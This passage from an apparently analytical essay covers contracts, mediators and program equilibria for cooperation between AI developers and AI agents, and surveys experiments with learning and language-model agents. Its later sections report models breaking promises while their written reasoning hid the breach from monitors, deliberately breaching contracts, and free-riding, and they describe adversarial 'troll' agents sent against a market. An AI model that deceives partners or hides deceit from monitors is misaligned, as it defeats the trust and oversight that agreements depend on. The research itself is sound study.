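A player who keeps two thirds of its own payoff and receives a third of the other's has the same incentives as one who cares half as much about the other's payoff as about its own. A weight of one half was the threshold for prosocial agents in the previous section, so exchanging rewards can substitute for caring about the other player.

The enforcer needs to see only what each party earned. This is an advantage if nobody can observe the parties' conduct, but earnings have to reflect the damage that a defector does. Two AI companies that shared their profits would care more about each other's losses but no more about harm to the public. Larger groups can also be difficult. In some of the games that Willis and colleagues analyse, the share of earnings that players must give away does not grow with the number of players, but in others they must give away almost everything.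 Willis and colleagues leave open who would enforce the agreement.

### Paying to leave

Sandholm and Lesser (1996) proposed contracts that an agent may leave by making a side payment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this payment changes the payoffs as a fine would, and any amount above 1 keeps both players in the contract. Unlike with a fine, the drafter expects an agent to pay occasionally, and wants it to leave only when the benefit of leaving exceeds the harm.

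Defecting in this game lowers the other player's payoff by 2, whatever the other player does, so the exit price should be 2, paid to that player. A player that would gain 1 by leaving the agreement then stays. If circumstances change so that it would gain 5, it leaves and pays 2, and the other player is no worse off. The much larger penalty in a forcing contract would have made it stay and give up the gain of 5 to spare the other player a loss of only 2.

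This reasoning fails if the harm falls on people outside the agreement. A price that compensates only the other signatories is then too low, and a party may pay to get out of a safety agreement just when the public most needs it to hold.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

Some parties cannot pay each other or have no court to enforce payment. Tewolde and colleagues describe an alternative, the mediator, which is a third party that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it, using a rule that everyone knows beforehand. The idea goes back to Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), and Ivanov and others (2023) brought it into multi-agent reinforcement learning.

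In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate get −1 each. If player 1 stays out and defects, the mediator defects for player 2, and player 1 gets −2. So each player does best to delegate if it expects the other to. Delegating is also safe, because a player who delegates alone gets what it would have got by defecting itself.

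A mediator has to control the action, because if it only gave advice, defecting would still be the better choice whatever the advice was. For AI developers, that might mean letting a third party decide whether a large training run goes ahead. The third party would need to be immune to money and pressure, and it may have interests of its own. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a finding that many standard auction designs become unworkable if the auctioneer can profit from what the bidders reveal.

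Mediators also cannot compensate anyone, so the factory would refuse to delegate to one that made it filter its waste, just as it would refuse an action contract.

### "I cooperate if you carry this same commitment"

Two parties can do without a mediator if each can inspect what the other has committed to. Tennenholtz (2004) and Kalai and others (2010) modelled this with programs that read each other before they act. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note that the "program" could also be a company's bylaws or a state's constitution.

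Tennenholtz's basic program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Call this program "match", and let the players choose between it and two simpler programs, one that always cooperates and one that always defects:

| | Player 2: match | Player 2: always cooperate | Player 2: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: match | −1, −1 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
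| Player 1: always cooperate | −3, 0 | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1: always defect | −2, −2 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If both players choose "match", both cooperate and get −1. If player 1 switches to any other program, player 2's program finds a difference and defects, so player 1 gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so both choosing "match" is an equilibrium without any payments, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game. The mediator's rule produces the same table, with "delegate" in place of "match", because in both cases a player cooperates only with someone bound by the same rule.

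Conditional promises depend on each player being able to inspect the program the other actually runs. If player 1 can display "match" while running "always defect", player 2's program cooperates, and player 1 gets 0 instead of −1. If player 2 detects the swap with probability $q$, and defects when it does, cheating brings player 1 an average of $-2q$. Honesty is better only if $q$ is above one half. A promise to pay can't make up for unreliable inspection unless the parties also have someone to collect the money.

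*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that this early form of *program equilibrium* is brittle because it requires an exact match. Two companies that worded equivalent commitments slightly differently would fail the test and defect against each other.

Critch and others (2022) studied a program that cooperates if it can prove, within a set length of proof, that the other program will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues explain that it cooperates with suitable programs whose code differs from its own, and that nobody can exploit it, because it never cooperates without a proof. Two copies of it cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement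 itself. If the statement that both programs cooperate had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate.

Software agents could base inspection on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. Schlegel and Sun describe how an outsider can verify cryptographically which code such an environment is running. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on these environments, for example by timing memory access. Commitments to code are also unreliable if inspectors cannot see all of the code or its owner can change it afterwards. A company is even harder to inspect, because reading its bylaws does not reveal whether its managers will follow them.

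### Why everyone may still refuse and defect

The table of programs has a second equilibrium. If player 2 always defects, player 1 gets −2 whether it plays "match" or defects, so it has no reason to adopt the commitment. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem from the previous section leaves the same possibility open. They note that unconditional defection by everyone remains an equilibrium under contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation.

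In their contract procedure, every player proposes a contract, the players vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect only if every player accepts it. Suppose both players plan to reject every contract and defect. If player 1 accepts instead, player 2's rejection still voids the contract, so player 1 gets −2 either way. Proposing a better contract doesn't help either. Neither player can gain by changing its plan alone, even at the moment of voting, so subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium.

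A single take-it-or-leave-it proposer does rule it out, because then only player 2's answer matters. If player 1 offers terms that leave player 2 with −1.9 instead of −2, rejecting every offer is no longer player 2's best response. Voting in turn extends this to several players. The last voter decides alone and accepts, the voter before can rely on this and also accepts, and so on back to the first.

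Even where a single proposer is unacceptable, the bad equilibrium may be easy to leave. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will adopt "match" with probability $p$ and otherwise defect. Player 1's expected payoff from adopting "match" is then $-2+p$, which is better than $-2$ for any $p$ above zero. The same holds for delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract. In a Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player who cooperates alone is worse off. But if adopting a commitment lowers a player's payoff by $c$, perhaps because a rival has to inspect the player's code, $p$ must be above $c$, and mutual suspicion can again keep both players from committing.

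### Matching the device to the enforcer

The choice depends mainly on what the available enforcer can see and do, and on whether somebody needs compensation for cooperating.

| Device | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Both defect | A way to transfer reward | Parties who would cooperate if they trusted each other |
| Action contract | Both can cooperate | Power to compel or block actions | Everyone gains from the agreed actions without being paid |
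| Unilateral side payments | Fragile or no cooperation, depending on the payoffs | Visible actions and a court to collect | Only with mutual acceptance or small, capped steps |
| Formal contract, single proposer | Both cooperate in every equilibrium | Proof of who defected and power to collect | Some parties need compensation |
| Exchange of reward shares | Both cooperate if each gives more than a third | Reliable figures for earnings | Conduct is hard to observe and earnings reflect the harm |
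| Priced exit | Both cooperate if the price is above 1 | Power to collect a set fee | Circumstances may change and only signatories bear the harm |
| Mediator | Both can cooperate | A trusted third party in control of the actions | Payments are impossible |
| Matching commitment | Both can cooperate | Credible inspection, before and after signing | No third party is available |

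## Training and prompting agents to make contracts: what the experiments found

The theorem on formal contracts describes agents that have already found their best responses. Real learners start by acting more or less at random, and language models sometimes reason badly, so either could miss a good contract. Christoffersen and colleagues tested reinforcement learners in work published between 2022 and 2024. Later experimenters let language models negotiate, and a few have now removed automatic enforcement.

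### Five games and the contracts written for them

Two of the five games last a single move. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma for $n$ players. Each gets $n$ if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, but in a mixed group the defectors get $n+1$ and the cooperators get 0. In the other, Public Goods, each agent invests an amount $a_i$ between 0 and 1. The pooled investment grows by 20 percent and the agents share it equally:

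$$R_i = \frac{1.2}{n}\sum_j a_j - a_i.$$

With two agents, an investment of 1 returns only 0.6 to the investor, so a selfish agent invests nothing. If both invested 1, each would gain 0.2.

The three longer games are closer to real problems. Cleanup is the game with the polluted river. Harvest has no river, and its apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so an agent that strips a patch bare gets more apples now but leaves fewer for everyone later. In Emergency Merge, $n-1$ cars approach a point where the road narrows, with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 for each step it takes to get through, while each car loses only 1, so cars that care only about their own time delay it.

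Christoffersen and colleagues wrote one form of contract for each game and left a single number, $\theta$, for the agents to choose.

| Game | Who pays, and for what | Range of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A defector pays $\theta$, which the others share | 0 to $n$ |
| Public Goods | An agent pays the others $\theta(1-a_i)$ for what it did not invest | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | An agent pays the others $\theta$ for eating an apple that has fewer than four others near it | 0 to 10 |
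| Cleanup | The others pay an agent $\theta$ for each piece of waste it removes | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | The ambulance pays each car $\theta$ per unit of distance the car is behind it at the merge, and a car in front pays the ambulance at the same rate | 0 to 100 |

Much of the work was done once these forms existed. In Public Goods, investing one more unit costs an agent 1, returns $1.2/n$ and saves it a payment of $\theta$. Full investment is therefore the best choice whenever

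$$\theta > 1 - \frac{1.2}{n},$$

which is 0.4 for two agents, 0.7 for four and 0.85 for eight. The agents had to find a number in that range. They did not have to discover that the contract should penalise money held back. The Harvest contract likewise already contains the insight that eating the last apples in a patch is what does the damage.

Christoffersen and colleagues designed the contracts by hand, and they suggest that future agents should learn which features of a situation to write into a contract. Deciding what to penalise could well be the hardest part of drafting a safety agreement, and these experiments don't test whether agents can do it.

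Because the contract was a single number, it also could not include a separate transfer at signing. In Cleanup, the payment per piece of waste had to be large enough to get an agent to clean, and the same payment determined how much of the gain the cleaner kept.

### Why ordinary training fails, and how MOCA repairs it

The simplest approach is to run a standard learning algorithm on the whole game, including the proposal and the vote. Christoffersen and colleagues call this vanilla contracting. It worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Cleanup with four and eight agents.

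Their likely explanation is that the agents have to learn which contracts to propose while they are still learning how to act under them. If the proposer in Cleanup offers to pay for waste removal early in training, the other agents have not yet learned how to clean, so the river stays dirty and the offer looks worthless. The proposer makes it less often, which gives the others fewer chances to learn what to do when they are paid to clean. Training can then settle on a poor contract, even though a good one was available from the start.

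Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) trains agents to play under contracts before it trains them to negotiate. For the first nine tenths of training, the program picks a value of $\theta$ at random, puts that contract in force, and lets the agents learn to play under it. The agents practise under both good and bad contracts this way, and learn to estimate what each contract is worth to them. The program then freezes the way they play, and in the remaining tenth they learn only which contracts to propose and which to accept.

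Unanimous acceptance is also rare early in training. Suppose there are eight agents, and each of the seven who vote starts out accepting half the time. All seven would accept a given proposal only once in 128 tries, so the proposer would almost never see what acceptance leads to. MOCA therefore samples a few voters and counts only their votes during training. A sample of two worked well, and in this example it raises the chance of acceptance to one in four. But training then no longer gives every agent the veto on which the theorem depends.

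Companies may face a similar difficulty when they negotiate over inspections that none of them has undergone. They could, as in MOCA, try out the terms before bargaining over them.

### How the trained agents did

Christoffersen and colleagues ran every game five times each with 2, 4 and 8 agents, and compared the total reward at the end of training. In separate training, each agent maximised its own reward. Gifting let agents give reward to one another without any commitment. In joint training, one central controller chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward.

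Agents with contracts outperformed joint training in several games. This is possible because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the joint controller may fail to find the best ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with MOCA reached the best total at all three group sizes, while separate training and gifting ended far below it. With eight players, though, a total close to the maximum doesn't necessarily mean that the agents cooperated, because it could also come from a group in which nearly everyone defects and pays the fine. If seven players defect and one cooperates, the defectors get 9 each, for a total of 63, compared with 64 if everybody cooperates. Having seven defectors and one cooperator is also an equilibrium under the contract for any $\theta$ between 1 and 8.

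The results from the longer games are more convincing. MOCA beat separate training and gifting in Cleanup, in Emergency Merge and in Harvest with four or eight agents, and it at least matched joint training. In Emergency Merge, vanilla contracting did about as well as MOCA because the best response to a contract is easy to learn. This game matters because the cars always lose time by letting the ambulance through, so selfish cars give way only if somebody compensates them.

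Harvest with two agents was an exception, where separate training gave the highest total, ahead of MOCA and joint training. Two agents seldom get in each other's way on such a large grid, so there was hardly any dilemma for a contract to solve.

In Public Goods, the other exception, vanilla contracting and joint training both did better than MOCA, especially in larger groups. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that investing everything is easy to learn in this game, so an early preference for promising contracts helps, whereas MOCA keeps practising under all contracts. The threshold calculated above fits this explanation. If the program draws $\theta$ evenly between 0 and 1.2, about 67 percent of contracts make full investment the best choice for two agents, but only 29 percent do for eight, so the larger group practises mostly under contracts that don't make full investment the best choice.

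Trained agents also make small mistakes, which can matter if complying with a contract leaves a party barely better off. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds small extra payments to discourage such deviations. In multi-step social dilemmas, its method could maximise welfare while changing the agents' rewards very little.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, use no payments. At every step each agent announces the action it plans to take, sees what the others have announced and decides whether to commit. The agents still rely on the environment to enforce their commitments. If all commit, it carries out the announced actions, and otherwise each agent acts as it likes. The training method lets an agent take account of how its own proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. They report higher rewards than contracts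 with transfers and than mediators in a range of social dilemmas. Some of that advantage may come from the better training method, since the agents in their comparison methods treat one another as part of the environment.

### From choosing a number to writing the terms

*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) applied contracts to agents run by language models in the video game Minecraft. The agents negotiated terms in ordinary English, rather than picking a number in a ready-made contract as in earlier experiments. A judge then assessed how the agents had carried out the terms.

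In one published negotiation, two agents called Gizmo and Glitch negotiated over a mound with 12 pieces of iron and 6 diamonds. The iron was worth 48 emeralds to Gizmo, and the diamonds were worth 30 to Glitch. Gizmo proposed that each mine what it valued most and that Gizmo pay Glitch 10 emeralds at the end, which would have left Gizmo with 38 and Glitch with 40. Glitch failed to subtract the payment from Gizmo's total, calculated that Gizmo would have 48, and asked for more. They settled on 11, which gave Gizmo 37 and Glitch 41. The contract was still efficient because the error affected only how they split the emeralds.

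In a Minecraft version of Cleanup, mushrooms regrow only if the players keep slime out of a river. Players did better under a contract that gave each of them one permanent job than under one that made them swap jobs regularly, because swapping took time. They did better under either contract than with none. Yocum and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the results show little more than that language models can write workable terms.

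### Six language models, four dilemmas and a vote

Tewolde and colleagues provide much broader evidence. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and paired it with every model, including itself. The experiment produced over 50,000 decisions.

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, the models played two games that require more steps of reasoning. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price between \$2 and \$5. If the prices differ, both players get the lower price, plus \$2 for the player who named it and minus \$2 for the other. A player therefore earns more by undercutting the other by \$1 than by matching their price, until both are down to \$2. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides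 whether to share the returns or keep them.

In the contract experiments, every model in a match drafted a contract. Each model then voted for all the drafts it approved of, and the winning draft took effect if everyone accepted it. The models used a similar procedure to choose the rule for a mediator, a third party that acts for players who delegate to it. Tewolde and colleagues also tried repeated play with the same partner, and two kinds of reputation system with changing partners. They scored each result on a scale where 0 percent is what players get if everybody defects and 100 percent is what they get if everybody cooperates.

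| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, a partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the 7 percent cooperation rate came mainly from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

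The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 rounds and models that earned less died out. The cooperative gain rose to nearly 100 percent because this removed the worst players, not because any model learned. A market in which users switch to better agents might work like this, but an agreement among a handful of AI companies has to work with whichever companies exist.

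All these mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, so the differences in their results reflect how well the models used them. The successful contracts were usually simple to follow once written. Contracts did better than mediation at first because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator, even when delegating was clearly their best choice.

Drafting contracts was harder in some games than in others. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 percent did, with Qwen's contracts accounting for the shortfall. In the Trust Game, five of the models succeeded only 50 to 67 percent of the time, while Claude reached 83 percent. The Trust Game may have been harder because its two players have different temptations. The second player can gain 10 points by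 keeping the returns, so a contract has to single out that player and impose a penalty of more than 10. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Claude's contracts tended to make cooperation an equilibrium but not the best reply to every move the other player could make.

However, a group needs only one good draft. In most of the games, with the Trust Game again the exception, at least one contract won every player's approval between 70 and 90 percent of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often.

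The models did not gain equally. When all six were equally common, the version of Gemini without reasoning earned 114 percent of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude earned 56 percent. A player can exceed 100 percent by collecting payments under a contract or by defecting while others cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Some outcomes behind the 80 percent average may therefore have been good for the group but poor for one member.

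Complexity is also a drawback of contracts. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues included a Stag Hunt, in which players need only trust each other. Every mechanism except contracts solved it for GPT-4o and Qwen.

### Contracts in code and contracts in plain language

A contract in CoopEval is a short list of payments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied contracts that have to cover a series of moves, and tested whether turning the terms into code helps. Their test, CT-Bench, is a board game on a four-by-four grid. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. To enter a red or blue square, a player needs a chip of that colour. Red begins with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the neutral corners. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus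 5 for each chip left over, and a player that never arrives gets nothing.

A player can promise to pay for some of its partner's moves if the partner does the same in return, but it can later break the promise. Without contracts, players failed to make 32 percent of the promised payments on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

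Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before the first move. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into a list of squares, stating who would supply chips for whom. Both players checked the list and had to accept it. From then on, the program transferred the chips automatically, and a player that could not supply the chips it owed scored zero. In a plain-language version, the conversation was the contract. A judge model reread it at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

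The experiment used 80 boards and six models from 2025, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On 20 of the boards, neither player could reach the goal alone.

| Contract | Share of the best possible joint score, all boards | Both players finished, boards where each needed the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 61% |
| Code | 89% | 79% |
| Plain language | 75% | 46% |

On the boards where each player needed the other, plain-language contracts covered as many squares as code contracts, about 2.6 per game. Two players who each need two chips from the other need four squares covered, so they still had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with code contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with plain-language contracts.

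Wyse and colleagues found that when models turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 percent of the time under plain-language contracts and 74 percent under code. The models with plain-language contracts seem to have treated the agreement as if it already covered everything they needed. A list of squares may make the gaps easier to see, though the experiment did not test that directly. People who draft a safety agreement in ordinary language could guard against the same mistake by attaching a list of what it covers and what the parties still have to settle.

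Code contracts helped some models much more than others. They raised the joint score of the small Qwen model from 52 to 82 percent of the maximum, that of the large Qwen model from 66 to 90, and that of GPT-4.1 from 72 to 88. The other three models had done well without contracts, and their scores hardly changed. When players could swap chips on the spot instead of promising future payments, code contracts raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 percent. One would expect this if contracts help mainly by making delayed promises safe.

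On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. Code contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change Red's. Yet the players had a large gain to divide, because covering one of Blue's moves takes 5 points from Red and may allow Blue to finish with up to 75. In the theorem, a proposer in Red's position would keep all of that gain. Red opened the negotiations, but the models often agreed to cover the same number of squares each.

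When the contract instead shared out the points for finishing, Red drove a harder bargain, and its gain depended heavily on what it knew. With GPT-4.1 playing both sides, Red secured a net 12.9 points if the players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 if they could not. Knowing how badly the other side needs a deal lets a party demand more, so in a negotiation between AI companies, the weaker party has a reason to resist disclosure even if it intends to comply.

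Self-play limits these results because a model and its copy share the same habits and blind spots, whereas real counterparties differ, and one may be much better at drafting contracts than the other. Most models also played each board only once.

### What language models do when nothing enforces the contract

In CoopEval and in the code contracts of CT-Bench, a program always carries out the terms, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models would have followed them without enforcement.

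*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested promises that were not binding. Models publicly announced what they would do in a game played once, and were then free to do something else. They broke their promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average. In games with two possible actions, they broke them in more than 70 percent of the cases where doing so was profitable. Their written reasoning usually did not mention breaking a promise, so a monitor that read it for signs of deceit would have missed many cases.

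*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a signed contract carries more weight, using three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. A caterer and a customer agree on prices, deliveries and payments over 11 weeks. The customer pays one week and the caterer delivers the next. Ingredients may spoil or become more expensive. Nobody punishes a breach, and the players cannot talk or renegotiate after signing.

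To measure honesty separately from bargaining skill, Sajja and colleagues gave the models ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that complied for as long as the model did. The models still breached in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol breached in 90 percent of its games as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 breached in 42 percent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 percent and Gemini in 16 percent. When the program played the caterer, it failed to meet the terms in only 3 percent of games.

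The models breached about as often when a contract was 95 percent likely to be achievable as when it was 55 percent likely, so difficult terms were not the reason for the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, about 94 percent of the customers' breaches and 56 percent of the caterers' were deliberate.

One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped. The customers who withheld the final payment also waited until the other side had nothing left to withhold. While future deliveries or payments were worth more than the saving from a breach, the partner's ability to walk away deterred breaches as a penalty would. Drafters who rely on this deterrent need to keep something of value outstanding until the last obligation is complete, such as a deposit that the parties get back only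 at the end.

When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to be the first to breach, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 3 and 13 percent. The models also earned less. With both kinds of guidance, customers earned about as much as the compliant program, so they had lost most of what they had gained by cheating, but caterers earned much less than the program. Whoever writes an agent's instructions usually profits from its breaches and may see no reason to forbid them.

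The models also had trouble drafting the contracts. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 percent of the deals left at least one side worse off than no deal. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models agreed on terms that were good for both on average. The models specified what should happen if a delivery fell short only when a prompt suggested it. A pause agreement would need such clauses more, because AI development is far less predictable than tomato prices.

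### When enforcement is partial or the parties have to pay for it

A few experiments test enforcement that falls between perfect and none. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 language-model agents, each of which can produce one of three goods and gains only from consuming the other two. In every trade, an agent can take the goods it is offered and keep its own. Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds while adding up to 16 "trolls", agents programmed to disrupt the market.

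One set of rules allowed two agents to sign a contract under which whoever breached it paid the victim 6 points. Mediation came out best, ahead of these contracts, whereas in CoopEval contracts did better than mediation. The fixed fine may be part of the reason, since it does not grow with the gain from breaching, as the fine in a forcing contract does. An agent that keeps its own goods can trade them elsewhere for goods worth 3 points a unit. If goods trade one for one, a fine of 6 is more than the gain from keeping one unit, equal to the gain from keeping two, and less than the gain from keeping three.

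Ng and Shen then spent six rounds improving their trolls' instructions to try to break the mediated market. The best attack cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent, but trade continued. Few studies in this literature test an agreement against parties who are trying to wreck it. However, the mediator was part of the simulation's program, so no attacker could bribe or deceive it.

Another option is to let the parties spend their own resources to punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents in a public goods game choose each round between a group whose members can spend tokens to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. Punishing a free rider helps everyone but uses up only the punisher's tokens, so each member would rather leave it to somebody else. Ng and Shen cite the paper as finding that traditional language models contributed 69 to 94 percent of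 what they could, while reasoning models contributed only 27 to 63 percent and explicitly reasoned that free riding would earn them more.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar test, in which the option to punish slightly lowered contributions among language models of various sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Among human players, it had raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. The models often punished the wrong players, and being punished in one round barely affected whom they punished in the next. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" did not help, which suggests that the problem was the cost of punishing rather than the word. Agents like these would need an outside enforcer, or at least a rule that fixes in advance who punishes a breach and who pays for the punishment.

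## Turning a safety promise into terms that can be checked and penalised

Suppose an AI company promises, "We will not train a much stronger model until our current one passes these tests." An arbitrator would struggle to decide whether the company had broken this promise, because the company could reply that the new model is not much stronger, that a subsidiary trained it, or that the old model passed an easier version of the tests. Companies that want their agreement to carry a fine have to write terms that rule out such replies before they sign.

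### What the terms have to settle

Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Fines also require terms specifying who must comply, what the auditor measures and who pays. The table below turns the promise into such terms, using invented numbers.

| Question | In the promise | In the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | "We" | The company, its subsidiaries, any later owner and any contractor that trains models for it |
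| What does the auditor measure? | "Much stronger" | The computation that went into training a model, with a limit of three times the company's largest model on the day of signing |
| What counts as a breach? | "Train" | Training beyond the limit without a certificate, or keeping an auditor out for more than 48 hours |
| Who pays? | Nobody | The company in breach pays a fixed sum, which the other signatories share |
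| What lifts the restriction? | "Passes these tests" | A named evaluator certifies that the current model passed a listed version of the tests |
| Who settles disputes? | Nobody | A panel that the signatories chose beforehand |

Without the rule on keeping auditors out, a company with something to hide would do best to refuse them access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how rivals could check each other's AI development, points to a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules. An AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

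The contract measures computation because "much stronger" is hard to measure before a model exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls this a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Auditors check only what is above the threshold. But a company could stay under the limit and still build something dangerous. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train does not show that the limit addresses the danger.

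The terms could instead depend on what a model can do. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead summarises, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops working on it. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. This follows the risk more closely than a limit on computing, but the contract then has to define a "similar" model, and a rival can always find some difference between its model and the one that failed.

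### Vague words and missing terms

Many safety promises contain phrases such as "appropriate safeguards". Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks most but not all dangerous requests. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether that is appropriate, so an arbitrator might excuse a careless company and fine a careful one.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out circumstances that matter, sometimes because nobody foresaw them and sometimes because the parties could observe them but not prove them to an outsider. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares these contracts to the goals that designers give AI systems, which are also incomplete. It emphasises that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, a contract to build a house need not say that the roof should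 keep the rain out. An arbitrator interpreting "appropriate safeguards" in an AI safety agreement has much less custom to draw on, because the systems and the precautions both change from year to year.

Precise terms can also fail when circumstances change. Wyse and colleagues warn that contracts written in code may do worse in volatile settings, where nobody can foresee every outcome. A reasonable compromise is to tie the fine to a number that the panel can revise on fixed dates, for reasons listed in the contract.

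Even a limit on computing involves some judgement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In its example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. A regulator or an agreement could then limit the share used for capabilities research.

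Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but they admit to having no crisp definition and many edge cases. For instance, a team that trains a model to find errors in other models' reasoning may also be learning how to make those models reason better. Larsen and Dean argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with computing it has labelled as something else. An auditor would therefore have to examine the results of the safety work as well as its label.

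### How reliable detection has to be

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other player does. Suppose an inspector catches a defector with probability $p$ and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability $q$, and anyone the inspector accuses pays a fine $\theta$ to the other player. A player then expects to pay $p\theta$ by defecting and $q\theta$ by cooperating. What it receives from the other player's fines does not depend on its own choice. Cooperating is therefore the dominant choice only if

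$$(p-q)\,\theta > 1.$$

With a fine of 1.5, $p$ has to be above two thirds if there are no false alarms, and above about 0.77 if the inspector wrongly accuses one cooperator in ten.

Vague terms make the difference between $p$ and $q$ in this formula small. Suppose an agreement requires "appropriate safeguards", and an arbitrator rules against 60 percent of the companies that broke it and 40 percent of those that kept it. The difference is 0.2, so the fine has to exceed five times what a defector gains. If the two rates are equal, no fine deters anyone.

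False alarms can also make signing unattractive. Between two players who both cooperate, wrongful fines cancel out on average, because each receives what the other pays. If the fines go to a regulator instead, each cooperator loses $q\theta$ on average. Mutual cooperation is worth only 1 more than mutual defection, so $q\theta$ has to be below 1 or the players would rather have no agreement. A fine can satisfy both conditions only if

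$$p > 2q.$$

The arbitrator in the example fails this test, since 0.6 is less than 0.8. No fine paid to a regulator could make that clause both effective and worth signing.

A defector will also choose whichever way of cheating is hardest to detect. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of detection is therefore the chance that the weakest check succeeds. If auditors would catch 90 percent of forbidden training runs in declared data centres but only 30 percent in hidden ones, $p$ is 0.3 and the fine has to be above 3.3. Better inspection of declared sites would not raise $p$. Baker and colleagues qualify their conclusion by noting that a company could combine small violations of several kinds.

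Several independent checks on the same kind of cheating help. Three checks that each catch 40 percent of breaches would together catch 78 percent. But if each check also accuses 5 percent of honest companies, the three together accuse 14 percent of them. The difference between the two combined rates is then 0.64, and a fine of 1.5 is slightly too small to deter cheating. Signatories could address this by inspecting more closely after a first alarm and imposing the fine only if the inspection confirms the breach.

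### When a company cannot pay the penalty

Expressed in money, the condition is $(p-q)\theta > G$, where $G$ is what a company gains by breaking the agreement. Nobody knows how large $G$ is in AI, but the market at stake is very large. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has been claiming a total addressable market of \$30 trillion.

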